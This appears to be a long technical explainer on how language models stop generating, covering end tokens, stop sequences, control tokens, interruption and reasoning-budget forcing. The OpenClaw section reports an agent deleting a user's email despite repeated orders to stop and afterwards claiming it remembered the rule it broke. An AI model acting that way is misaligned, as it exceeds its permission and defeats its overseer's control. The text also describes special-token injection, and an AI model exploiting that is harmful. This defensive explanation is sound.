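# Stop tokens and interruption signals in language models, compared with learned refusal and kill switches

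## How a language model stops generating

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes only which token is likely to come next, and that computation has no natural end, so something has to end the output. Usually this is a stop token, a reserved symbol that the model emits when its answer is complete. A person or another program can also interrupt the model from outside. Two related mechanisms serve safety more directly. Learned refusal is a trained tendency to decline a request in ordinary words. A kill switch halts a running AI system, or access to it, without needing the model's cooperation. All of these mechanisms differ in who issues the stop and who enforces it. With a stop token, the model issues the stop and the software that runs the model enforces it.

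### The generation loop

The software that runs the model, called the server, generates text in a loop. It gives the model a list of tokens, at first just the user's prompt, and the model returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. The server converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the list and runs the model on the longer list.

A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If s(v) is the score of token v, its probability is exp(s(v)) divided by the sum of exp(s(w)) over all tokens w in the vocabulary. An exponential is never zero, so every token has some chance at every step, however small.

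How the server picks a token from the probabilities is a separate choice that matters a good deal for stopping. Plain sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. Operators can also set a temperature, a number by which the server divides the scores before converting them to probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens.

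The end-of-sequence token is an entry in the vocabulary, and it is scored, selected and added to the output like any other token. Code in the server then ends the output. In vLLM, a widely used open-source server, a function compares the last token with the recorded end-of-sequence token and marks the request as finished if they match. The function skips this comparison if the operator has turned on the ignore_eos setting, so generation continues past the token. It also doesn't end generation while the output is shorter than a minimum that the operator can set. EasyDeL, another serving library, checks the length limit before checking for the end token.

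The check for the end token can also be missing by accident. Forgather's developer guide *eos and generate stopping* describes how the generation function in Hugging Face's Transformers library checks a list of stopping criteria after each token. The end-token criterion is active only if the configuration specifies an end token. If that entry is missing, the model can produce the end token in the right place and generation can still continue.

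Even in a mathematical description, an end-of-sequence token needs a separate rule to end the text. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, uses sequences of one standard length, so it has to add a rule that every position after an end-of-sequence token holds a blank padding token with probability 1.

### How training teaches the model when to end

The model learns to emit the end token from training texts that end with it. AI21's *When will a language model stop generating text?*, documentation for the company's older Jurassic-2 models, describes pre-training on texts with an end token appended. Training raises the probability the model gives to each token that actually came next, given everything before it, and at the end of a text that is the end token. After enough examples, the model gives the end token a high probability wherever the preceding words resemble a finished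 text. The explainer *How LLMs Know When to Stop Talking?* illustrates this with a question about the capital of France, where the end token directly follows "Paris".

Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, points out that training treats the end token like any other token, with no special loss term or incentive, and that researchers do not understand what makes a model emit it. He trained small recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-size internal state from one step to the next, to copy a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times and then emit the end token. In one type of network, the internal state held something like a countdown. States with the same number of tokens left lay close together, regardless of how many copies the instruction had asked for. At the boundary between two copies, Dräger then shifted the state to where it would be with one copy fewer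 to go. The otherwise unchanged network ended one copy early and reproduced the shortened sequence correctly in 94.4% of new cases, which is good evidence that the countdown causes the stop. A second type of network solved the same task with rotating components that cancelled each other during copying and lined up near the end. Since the mechanism differed even between small networks trained on the same toy task, it would be rash to assume that the transformers behind current chatbots use either one.

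A model learns when to produce its end token from training examples, so where it stops reflects patterns in those examples. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, collects earlier findings of models stopping too early and too late. Kulikov and colleagues observed in 2021 that translation models assigned too much probability to short outputs, so they stopped too early. Yue and colleagues reported in 2024 that models fine-tuned on long image captions kept going after they had covered everything in the picture. Newman and colleagues found in 2020 that a model trained without an end token on a formal language of nested brackets could handle sequences up to ten times longer than those in its training data. They suspected that the end token leads a model to count and to stick to the lengths it saw in training.

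### The stopping probability

Let h(t) be the stopping probability at step t, meaning the chance that the model emits the end-of-sequence token there, given that it has not done so earlier. Statisticians use the same quantity, under the name of hazard, for the failure of machines and the death of patients, and *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (2026) carries it over to text. To get past n tokens, an output has to escape the end token at every one of the n steps, so the chances multiply:

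P(length > n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

Suppose the probability h of generating the end token is 0.01 at every step. The expected length, including the end token, is the sum of P(length > n) over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which equals 1/h, or 100 tokens. The chance of exceeding 500 tokens is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If h is 0.0001 instead, the expected length rises to 10,000 tokens and the chance of exceeding 500 rises to about 95%.

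Lowering the end token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 requires a drop of only about 4.6 in its score, with all other scores unchanged, because softmax uses exponentials. An operator can impose this drop directly with a negative logit bias, a number added to a token's score before the server picks the next token.

In practice, the stopping probability h varies greatly with the text so far, and two answers to the same prompt can diverge early. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) therefore averages the product above over all possible outputs for a prompt. The study generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from real chat conversations. A constant stopping probability implies an exponential distribution of lengths, which fitted only 10.7% of the prompts acceptably. The log-t distribution, which has a much heavier tail, fitted 93.1%. The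 longest tenth of the responses accounted for 35.7% of all the text, and the 99th percentile of length was on average almost eleven times the median.

The paper attributes the long tail to outputs that settle into a low stopping rate and stay there. Halfway through a block of structured data such as JSON, the model gives the end token almost no probability until the closing bracket. A mix of high and low stopping rates produces more very long outputs than a constant rate with the same average length. If half the answers to a prompt end at a rate of 0.01 per token and half at 0.0001, the average length is 5,050 tokens and 6.8% of answers run past 20,000, compared with 1.9% under the constant rate. The paper also proves that, if very low stopping rates are common enough, P(length > n) shrinks only like a power of 1/n, far more slowly than the exponential decay under a constant rate.

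Servers limit output length partly to bound the compute a request can use. If output lengths follow a log-t distribution, which has no finite mean, the expected compute per request is finite only because of this limit. In vLLM the setting is max_tokens, which defaults to 16. The limit applies regardless of content, so it can cut the output off in the middle of a sentence.

### Outputs that never end

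The other reason is that some outputs would never end. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that generation ends with probability 1 if the sum of the stopping probabilities over all steps is infinite. Stopping probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition. With 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite, and by the product formula half of all outputs never end, even though the end token is possible at every step.

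Ordinary models, at least as mathematical objects, have zero probability of generating an infinite sequence. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) proved this for many popular families of models in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*. An earlier argument by Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, shows why. The internal values of most networks stay within fixed bounds, so the score of the end token cannot fall indefinitely, and its probability stays above some constant ξ greater than zero. The chance of generating more than t tokens is then at most (1 − ξ)^t, which approaches zero as t grows.

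But that guarantee applies to sampling from the model's own probabilities, whereas greedy, top-k and nucleus decoding discard most of the vocabulary at each step. The model with a constant stopping probability of 0.01 writes 100 tokens on average under plain sampling. Under greedy decoding, it never stops if some other token always has a probability above 0.01, as some token will in any ordinary text. Welleck and colleagues proved a more general result by constructing a network that always ranks the end token last. Sampling from the network's full distribution produces only finite texts, but any decoding method that drops even the lowest-ranked token always produces an endless one. The theorem covers greedy decoding, beam search (which follows several candidate texts in parallel), top-k and nucleus sampling. It shows that such a network can exist but does not establish how often trained models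 behave this way.

In one test, GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019, was fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and continued passages by greedy decoding. It was still writing at the 500-token limit in 37.91% of cases. This doesn't prove that it would never have stopped, but the real continuations were seldom that long. A modified GPT-2, whose stopping probability could only rise from step to step, always finished within the limit. However, its predictions were worse: its perplexity, a measure of error in guessing the next token, was 27.25 instead of 20.92. For top-k and nucleus sampling, the problem can be fixed without changing the model, by keeping the end token among the candidates at every step.

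Training on better data made repetition rarer in models after GPT-2, but it returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if any 30-gram, a run of thirty consecutive units of text, appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, compared with 4% for its larger teacher model. Each repeat raises the probability of another and lowers the probability of every other token, including the end token. Higher temperatures removed most of the loops, though the small models still wrote longer answers than their teacher.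 The length of the working also seems to matter. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), one reasoning model looped at low temperature when it reasoned at length, but never with reasoning switched off.

Server developers have added a check for repetition that does not depend on the end token. vLLM can compare the end of the output with the text just before it and stop generation if the same pattern has occurred a set number of times.

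### Where a stop comes from

A request to stop generation can be sent in-band or out-of-band. An in-band signal is part of the text the model reads, as when a user types "stop" into a chat. It works only if that text changes the model's scores enough for the end token to be selected. An out-of-band signal acts directly on the server or the process, so the model's scores play no part. In vLLM, for example, a client can cancel a request in progress with an ABORT message, and the response then lists "abort" as its stop reason.

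Stops also differ in where the decision falls, and there are four places for it.

| Place of decision | Examples | Who issues the stop | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | End-of-sequence token, learned refusal | The model | The server, on the end token |
| Server | Length limit, stop sequence, repetition check, cancelled request | The developer, operator or client | The server |
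| Separate classifier | A second model that flags harmful output | The classifier | The server or the application around it |
| Infrastructure | Ending the process, cutting the power, revoking access | The operator or an authority | Operating system, hardware or network |

A stop sequence is a string the developer chooses, and the server ends the output when the model generates it. Kill switches belong mostly in the bottom row of the table. Learned refusal doesn't fit neatly in the top row, because a refusal is ordinary text that the server treats like any other answer. Generation ends only when the end token follows the refusal.

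The weights don't enforce any of the stopping mechanisms in the table. Training puts the tendencies to refuse and to emit the end token into the weights, so someone who downloads an open model and runs it on their own machine gets both. They can keep or remove the length limit, the classifier and the line of code that acts on the end token.

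## Stop sequences and reserved tokens enforced by the server

Developers can set stopping conditions in addition to the end-of-sequence token. The most common is the stop sequence, a string such as "###" or "User:". The developer sends a list of these strings with each request, but the server does not pass it on to the model. If the model wouldn't otherwise write the string, the developer has to ask for it in the prompt. For example, a prompt in Sarvam AI's *How to control where the model stops using `stop`* includes an instruction to end answers with "###".

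### Matching text

Models output numbers that each stand for a token in the vocabulary, and a program called a tokenizer converts between these numbers and text. vLLM converts each new token to text, appends it to the output and searches for every stop string on the list. For a string of L characters, it searches the new characters and the L − 1 characters before them, so that it catches matches that began in an earlier token. When it finds a match, vLLM cuts the output just before the string and returns the string it found. Developers can choose to keep the string in the output.

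The server matches stop sequences literally, so "stop" matches inside "stopped" and "nonstop" but does not match the capitalized "Stop". If the developer has set a minimum output length, a stop sequence that falls entirely within that minimum has no effect.

When a server streams an answer to users as the model writes it, it can't take back text it has already sent. vLLM therefore holds back the last few characters, one fewer than the length of the longest stop sequence. If that sequence is "User:", it holds back four. If the output so far ends in "Use" and the next token is "r:", the match is complete and the user never sees any of it, but if the next token is "ful", the server sends the held text as further characters arrive. A Rust library on Docs.rs keeps a similar buffer, which its code calls a "jail", and searches for all the stop sequences in a single pass.

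### Matching token numbers

A server can also stop generation by checking token IDs. vLLM accepts a list of stop token IDs and checks the latest token against it, right after checking for the end token. This works well for special tokens, which each have exactly one ID, but badly for ordinary text, because a model can spell the same word with different tokens.

Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, documentation for the Transformers library, illustrates this with the stop sequence "stop". The model can generate it as a single token, as "st" and "op", or with extra letters attached, as in "st" and "opera" or "las" and "topper". A check for the single token's ID would catch only the first.

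Hugging Face's matcher handles these cases by working backwards from the latest token. Suppose the model has written "s", "to" and "pped". The last token begins with "p", the final letter of "stop", leaving "sto" to be found. The token before it, "to", matches the end of "sto", and the first token supplies the "s". The library works out the possible overlaps for the whole vocabulary in advance, so it doesn't have to compare strings during generation. But the matcher can miss a stop sequence containing Chinese or Japanese characters, because tokenizers sometimes split one character across several tokens, none of which decodes to readable text alone.

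By default, the decoding code in vLLM's *detokenizer utils* leaves special tokens out of the text, so a string search cannot find them and the server has to match their token numbers. The Rust library checks token numbers first, then strings. Some models need more than one stop token. Code for Microsoft's BitNet model, in a copy hosted by Morph, lists two, one for the end of a text and one for the end of a conversational turn.

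### Ending an answer, ending a turn and calling a tool

In structured output, a stop sequence marks where the useful part ends. The developer asks for a record followed by a delimiter, and the server discards the delimiter and saves the cost of generating more text. OpenAI allows up to four stop sequences per request in its Chat Completions interface. In an example on its help page, the prompt leads the model to write "Hello world", the stop sequence is "world", and the developer gets back "Hello".

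When a prompt looks like a conversation transcript, the model may answer and then write the user's next question too, because the other speaker's line is the most likely continuation. Sarvam AI recommends "User:" as a stop sequence in this case, which cuts the output before the invented question starts. Models trained for chat usually emit an end-of-turn token after the answer instead.

When a model calls a tool, the stop hands the work over to another program. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, documentation for the company's Claude models, describes the loop:

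1. The developer sends a question along with descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model writes a structured call with the name of a tool and its inputs, and generation stops.
3. The developer's program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The program sends the conversation back, and the model continues from there.

The loop repeats until the model stops for some other reason. The developer's program runs the tool, so at each pause it can inspect the call and decline to carry it out.

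Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, so control doesn't return to the developer's program between calls. Instead, the server limits the loop of model and tool calls, by default to ten iterations per request. If the model calls a server tool and a tool the developer runs at the same time, the server stops and waits for the developer's result before running its own tool.

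### Stop reasons

The program that receives an output needs the reason it ended, which the stop reason field provides. In Anthropic's interface, this field has seven possible values.

| Stop reason | What ended the output | What the program should do |
|---|---|---|
| end_turn | The model finished its answer | Use the answer |
| max_tokens | The output reached the limit set in the request | Raise the limit or ask for a continuation |
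| stop_sequence | The server matched one of the developer's strings | Read the field that names the string |
| tool_use | The model called a tool | Run the tool and return the result |
| pause_turn | The loop for server-run tools reached its limit | Send the response back unchanged to continue |
| refusal | Claude declined the request, a value that safety classifiers return | Read the category and retry on another model |
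| model_context_window_exceeded | The conversation filled the context window, the most text the model can process at once | Treat the answer as incomplete |

All seven stop reasons arrive in successful responses, not as error codes, so a program that checks only for errors will treat a truncated answer as complete. If the length limit cuts off a tool call, the program can't run it, and Anthropic advises repeating the request with a higher limit. In a streamed response, the stop reason arrives only after the text, so users may read a truncated answer before the program can detect the problem.

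Even with end_turn, Claude sometimes returns an empty response of two or three tokens after a tool result. One common cause is that the developer adds text after every tool result, and Claude follows the pattern by ending its turn. Removing the added text helps. If the problem continues, the developer can send a new message asking the model to continue. Sending the empty response back doesn't help, because the model has already treated the turn as complete.

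In agents, which call tools over many turns, the stop reason may not explain why the run ended. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents lets developers limit the number of turns. When a run reaches the limit, the toolkit ends it and returns a separate turn-limit error. The stop reason still describes the last message, so it may be `tool_use`, meaning that the model had called a tool and would otherwise have continued.

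Other interfaces give less detail about why a response ended. IBM's returns "stop" for both a natural ending and a matched stop sequence. OpenAI has a separate value for tool calls, but a developer's test in the forum thread *Function call with finish_reason of stop*, from around late 2024, found it unreliable. The reason was "tool_calls" in all 500 responses when the request let the model choose whether to call a tool, and in all 500 when it required a call, but it was "stop" in all 500 when the request named a specific function. Programs that depend on the distinction should also check whether the response contains a tool call.

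### Reserved control tokens

Chat models also need markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If the markers are ordinary text, users can type them. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes this weakness in the company's first tokenizer, which encoded the markers around a user's instruction as ordinary text, in about three tokens each. A user who typed the closing marker in the middle of a message could make the rest of the message appear to be outside the instruction.

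Mistral's later tokenizers give each marker its own token number, which the model first encounters during fine-tuning. The software encodes the user's message separately, then places the marker numbers around it. If a user types out a marker, the text should produce only ordinary tokens, which have no special role in training.

Whether a user can insert a real special token by typing its characters depends on how the server's code encodes the message. OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, offers three ways to handle such text. By default it raises an error, because special tokens can be used to trick a model, according to the copy of its source code at GeneNetwork. Developers can also have it encode the characters as ordinary text or convert them into the real special token. In the example in Gemfury's copy, the spelling of the end-of-text token becomes either the single number 50256 or seven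 ordinary tokens: a bracket, a bar, "end", "of", "text", another bar and another bracket.

In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared this to SQL injection, an attack in which a database executes text from a user as a command. Willison (2024) relayed the warning in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*. A repost of that piece reproduces Karpathy's demonstration, in which a tokenizer turned a typed end-of-text marker into the real token. Karpathy recommended switching this conversion off and adding special tokens only in code. A tokenizer in PyTorch's documentation works this way, encoding typed special tokens as regular text and adding the real start and end tokens itself.

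Raising an error is also safe, but it rejects legitimate text. In *Disallowed special token found*, krzysztop, a user of the coding company Sourcegraph, describes working on files that teach how language models work. The coding assistant rejected the files because they contained the written forms of special tokens. A forum reply explained that this was a deliberate protection against prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Encoding the written forms as ordinary text would have kept the protection and let the assistant read the files.

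A real end token in the prompt doesn't by itself end the answer, because vLLM's server code checks only the tokens the model has generated. The effect of an end token in the prompt depends on the model, which has learned in training that text after such a token belongs to something new. The model may therefore disregard what came before the token, or do something else that nobody planned for.

### What an exact match misses

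Harmless text can contain the stop sequence. Pan, in *The Stop-Sequence Footgun*, describes a support chatbot that uses "###" as its stop sequence. A customer pastes in notes whose headings begin with "###", the model answers in the same format, and the server cuts the answer off at its first heading. Pan doesn't measure how often this happens, but the failure follows directly from how matching works. Developers can easily miss it when the interface reports every such stop as a natural ending.

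Reasoning models can cause the same failure in another way. In the forum thread *Does o1-mini officially support the "stop" parameter?*, a developer got a normal answer from o1-mini with an unusual delimiter, "@@@", but warned that a delimiter explained in the prompt would probably also appear in the model's hidden reasoning. The match would then end generation before the answer began and produce a server error. That may be one reason OpenAI dropped stop sequences from later reasoning models. Microsoft's documentation lists o3 and o4-mini as not supporting them, and a developer in *Does gpt 5.4 not support "stop" sequences with the chat.completions api?* reports that GPT-5.4 rejects them with an error. OpenAI's newer Responses interface has no stop setting, according to the thread *Does Responses API support `stop` parameter or not?*. For GPT-5.1, a reply in *Stop sequence doesn't work with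 gpt-5.1-chat-latest* suggests using a fixed JSON format or a tool call to mark where the output ends.

Pan recommends generating a long random delimiter for every request, since a user's text will almost never contain it by chance. However, a model that repeats the delimiter while planning its answer will still trigger the stop. Pan also recommends special tokens, arguing that users cannot type them, but that is true only if the server encodes typed spellings of those tokens as ordinary text.

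If a developer uses "###" to end answers, dangerous instructions that don't contain it run to their natural end, with the same stop reason as a harmless answer. Listing harmful words as stop sequences helps little, because the same content can appear in other words or another language, and a safety leaflet that uses a listed word gets cut off. vLLM has a related setting that blocks listed words without ending the output. It encodes each word with and without a leading space and blocks the token that would complete either version. It doesn't cover other combinations of tokens that produce the same letters, as in the "stop" example.

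People who run an open-weight model also control its stop settings. In vLLM, they can leave the list of stop sequences empty or apply a logit bias of −100 to the end token, which divides its odds by about 3 × 10^43. Forgather's guide shows how to replace the end token with any other token for a single call. In an example from Hugging Face, a speech-recognition model transcribes a sentence about the painter Frederick Leighton after the user has made the word "can" the end token. The transcript stops at "and can", halfway through the sentence. The server enforces this stop like any other, although the word doesn't indicate whether the sentence is finished or safe.

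## Interrupting a model while it is generating

Developers set length limits and stop sequences before generation begins. Once generation is under way, someone can cancel the request, have the program pause until a person approves the next step, or type "stop" into the conversation. People call all three "stopping" the model. The choice makes little difference for a chatbot that only writes text, but it matters much more for an agent, because an agent's tool calls change things outside the conversation and none of these methods reverses a change already made.

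| Act | What halts | What state remains | What has already taken effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the request | Generation, and in an agent the whole run if the software is built for it | The conversation so far, if the application saved it | Text the user has seen and tool calls that have finished |
| Pausing for approval | The loop of model and tool calls | The message history and the pending call | Earlier tool calls, but not the one awaiting approval |
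| Typing "stop" | Nothing, unless software recognizes the words or the model complies | The whole conversation, plus the new message | Finished calls, and any that finish before the model reads the message |

### Cancelling the request

Cancelling a request is an out-of-band signal. The unfinished answer isn't necessarily lost, because an application that saved the partial text can send it back later and have the model continue.

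Interrupting an agent is more complicated because one task takes many requests to the model, and cancelling the current request leaves the agent's program free to send the next one. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes orders through chat apps, can therefore cancel everything in a session at once. OpenClaw's *Command queue* explains that the software cancels the messages waiting in the queue before it aborts the active run, because otherwise the next message could start new work in a session the user was trying to shut down. The software also checks that whoever sends the abort has authority over the work.

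Users have to separately stop any background process that the agent has started. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* tells users to ask the agent to run a kill command for that process. This method relies on the model to carry out the request, but the process is ordinary software, so a person at the machine could also end it through the operating system.

If an abort arrives after the model has called a tool but before the result comes back, the saved conversation contains a call without a result. OpenClaw used to fill such gaps with artificial results, which could cause the model provider's interface to reject the conversation. OpenClaw (2026) stopped doing this for aborted turns in a February release.

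### Pausing for approval

Genkit, a library for building applications on language models, can pause an agent partway through a task. Genkit's *Pause generation using interrupts* describes an interrupt as a special kind of tool. The model calls it like any other tool, but the library then halts the agent's loop and returns control to the developer's program.

The simplest use is asking the user a question. A model planning a barbecue, for example, might call a question tool with a list of choices. The program shows the choices to the user and sends the answer and the message history back to the model, which then continues. The model may call the tool several more times before it finishes the plan.

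Approving an action takes more steps. Genkit's example is a tool that transfers money:

1. The model calls the transfer tool with the details of the payment.
2. The tool's code looks for an approval. The first call has none, so the code returns an interrupt and transfers nothing.
3. Genkit pauses the loop and gives the program the pending call, with "interrupted" as the stop reason.
4. The program asks the user to confirm the transfer.
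5. If the user agrees, the program sends back the message history and restarts the pending call with an approval attached.
6. The tool's code runs again, finds the approval and makes the transfer.

The approval reaches the tool as data from the developer's program, so the model can't produce it by writing that the user has agreed. This makes it a much stronger safeguard than the question tool, which pauses the loop only if the model calls it. The model can call the transfer tool any number of times, but no money moves until the program sends the approval.

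The safeguard covers only the tool that contains the check. If the agent can move money another way, such as through a general command line, that route needs its own check. The position of the check also matters, because a restart runs the tool's code from the beginning and repeats any work that comes before the check.

### Typing "stop" into the conversation

A message typed while the model is generating has no effect until a program adds it to the text the model reads, and how long that takes depends on the program.

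When a new message arrives during a run, OpenClaw by default lets the agent finish the tool calls of its current turn, then adds the message before the next call to the model. Users can change this setting so that OpenClaw holds new messages until the whole run ends, or aborts the run when one arrives.

Even when a user's typed "stop" reaches the model, it is only an in-band signal, a request that nobody enforces. The model may apologize and end its turn, or it may make another tool call. The software carries out that call unless it has a check like the one in Genkit's transfer tool.

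In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described an incident in which several such requests failed. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the chat. She had asked OpenClaw to check an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room in the context window. By her account, her instruction not to act was lost during compaction.

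The agent then began deleting email. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands, one of which included a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and killed the processes there, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

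Krebs on Security (2026) tells the same story, as does Ahmed's (2026) Fortune column, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. All these accounts rest on Yue's own posts, so they don't confirm one another. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* raised the possibility that none of it was real, though Yue publicly called it her own "rookie mistake", which she had little apparent reason to invent.

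The cause is less certain than the sequence of events. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the agent afterwards wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, and that it remembered the rule and had broken it. Its claim to remember the rule is hard to reconcile with the rule having been lost in compaction. But the agent wrote this after Yue had confronted it, when her complaint was in its context, and a model's later account of its behavior is weak evidence of what its context contained at the time.

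A typed stop could have worked without depending on the model's response. OpenClaw compares incoming messages with a list of stop phrases and aborts the run when one matches, much as a server matches stop sequences in the output. According to a reply to Yue that PC Gamer cites, the single word "stop" would have ended the run. She typed variations on it but never the word by itself. If the software already held other messages until the current tool calls had finished, a command that looped through the inbox would also have delayed when the model could read them.

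OpenClaw release 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, extended the list. The release notes don't mention her, but the new phrases include "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and the software now accepts exclamation marks after them. The current list also contains "stop don't do anything", so any of Yue's three orders would now abort the run. The phrase still has to be the entire message, so "Please stop deleting my email" would go to the model as ordinary text. Looser matching would catch that sentence, but it could also abort a run when a user wrote "stop after the first twenty".

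Other proposed remedies deal with the missing instruction. Tom's Hardware mentions that users can record standing rules in a memory file that survives compaction. This makes the rules more likely to stay in the model's context, but nothing forces the model to follow them. In a comment on the Krebs article, Josh Devon, who was promoting his own extension for OpenClaw, argued for checking every tool call against a fixed policy and refusing the forbidden ones. That would have worked even with the instruction gone, provided the policy recognized the deletions. Yue's agent was deleting email through general terminal commands, which are harder to screen than calls to a dedicated delete tool.

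### Ending or extending the reasoning phase

A reasoning model first writes its working, then an end-of-thinking token, then its answer, and finally an end-of-sequence token. The server can insert the end-of-thinking token before the model would have emitted it, or withhold it when the model does emit it.

*s1* (January 2025) introduced this technique as budget forcing, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes how to use it to shorten or lengthen a model's reasoning. To shorten the reasoning, the server adds the end-of-thinking token, and optionally the words "Final Answer:", once the reasoning reaches a maximum length, then lets the model continue. To lengthen it, the server suppresses the token and can add the word "Wait", after which the model usually goes back over what it has written.

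Asking the model to keep its reasoning short works much less well than forcing it to stop. In one *s1* experiment, the prompt stated a limit on the number of thinking tokens. Across five limits, the model averaged between 7,108 and 8,263 tokens, far exceeding the small limits. When the server also forced the reasoning to end at the limit, the averages were 1,024, 2,048, 4,031, 5,664 and 6,330 tokens. A similar experiment used 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, and limited the number of reasoning steps instead. Under the smallest limit, the model averaged 7,252 tokens without forcing and 1,517 with it.

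Researchers have since used the end-of-thinking token to set the exact length of a model's reasoning. One procedure in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) keeps adding "Wait" until the reasoning reaches a chosen number of tokens, then allows the end-of-thinking token. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces "Wait" with a new, trained special token, which improved performance more than "Wait" did. *Continually self-improving AI* reports that blocking the end of reasoning two, four and six times in a row continued to help only to some extent.

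Whoever runs the server can intervene in the middle of a model's reasoning, but customers of closed models generally can't because the companies' interfaces don't allow it. An attacker who can get an end-of-thinking token into the model's input may also be able to cut the reasoning short against the user's wishes.

### Tests of interruption

Forcing a model to stop reasoning doesn't guarantee a short or useful answer. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues tested this in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), using mathematics and programming problems, some of which take a model several minutes. They let each model finish its reasoning once, then cut that reasoning at points from 10% to 90% of its length, inserted an interruption and let the model continue. The main results cover the open models Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. The version presented at the International Conference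 on Machine Learning in 2026 adds results for DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron-3-Nano.

In the hard interrupt, the researchers inserted the end-of-thinking token. Accuracy was generally higher the later they inserted it, which means that partial reasoning was useful. But on harder problems, an early interrupt often made the answer longer, sometimes ten times as long as after full reasoning, because the models continued reasoning in the answer. The paper calls this reasoning leakage. A stricter version also supplied the opening of the answer, such as the start of a code block. This made answers to mathematics problems shorter and less accurate. It had little effect on programming, where the models often kept reasoning in code comments.

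Even under the stricter version, the smallest model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, gave its answer, failed to emit the end-of-sequence token and then wrote out its reasoning. The end-of-thinking token alone is therefore a poor way to limit computing time. An operator who needs a firm limit also has to cap the total output length.

In the soft interrupt, the researchers inserted a request to answer faster but let the model keep reasoning. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally wrote less, while Magistral changed little. When the request came at 90% of the reasoning, some models wrote more than they would have without it because they discussed the request. Accuracy held up on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on hard ones.

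Much of that loss came from what the paper calls panic, in which the model abandons its reasoning almost immediately and gives a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues counted a response as panic if the model closed its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining context. In one passage they attribute up to 80% of the performance loss to panic, and in another they attribute over 90% of the new errors to it. Training or prompting a model to reason briefly doesn't seem to prevent panic. When they prompted Qwen3-8B to reason in short drafts and interrupted it at 30%, its panic rate on AIME problems was 13.1%, compared with 3.8% without the drafts.

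The third kind of interruption gave the model new information. The researchers altered a problem, let the model start on the altered version and then sent a correction. In one programming problem, the correction changed the lowest possible score from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. In about 80% of the resulting errors, the model's output expressed doubt about the correction and went back to the wording it had started with, although the system prompt included a notice that updates might arrive. GPT-OSS did this much less than the other models.

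After the correction, the researchers inserted a sentence, written as if by the model, stating that the update really came from the user. This solved the problem on the easier mathematics sets but helped only partly on AIME and programming. Sending corrections as a new user message worked slightly worse than placing them inside the model's reasoning with the added sentence.

The corrections are the closest of these tests to Yue's situation, since the model must prioritize a late message over a long stretch of earlier text. But the resemblance is limited because Wu and colleagues interrupted each problem once, gave the models no tools, and never told a model to abandon the task. Their results measure how well a model answers early or changes course, not how often agents obey an order to stop.

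### Speech models that listen while they speak

People often interrupt each other in conversation, so a voice assistant has to handle interruptions. Many speech models are half-duplex, meaning that they alternate between listening and speaking. A half-duplex model can't process the user's speech while it is speaking, so a separate program has to detect the user's voice and stop the model's speech. Full-duplex models process the user's speech while they generate their own.

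*Language Model Can Listen While Speaking* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2024) presented an early design built mainly for interruption. One channel of the model generates speech as a sequence of tokens, and another continuously encodes incoming sound. The model combines the two at each generation step, so what the user says can affect the next token, and the model can detect in real time that the user wants to take the turn. A text model, by contrast, receives a new message only when the software adds it to the input.

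Among later systems, *Noise Adaptive Streaming Audio-Visual Speech Token Enhancement* (2026) contrasts those with separate listening and speaking components, such as Freeze-Omni and MinMo, with Moshi, which handles both streams of speech tokens in a single model. The paper proposes a way to make full-duplex models more robust to noise without retraining them, which matters for interruption because the signal to stop arrives as sound.

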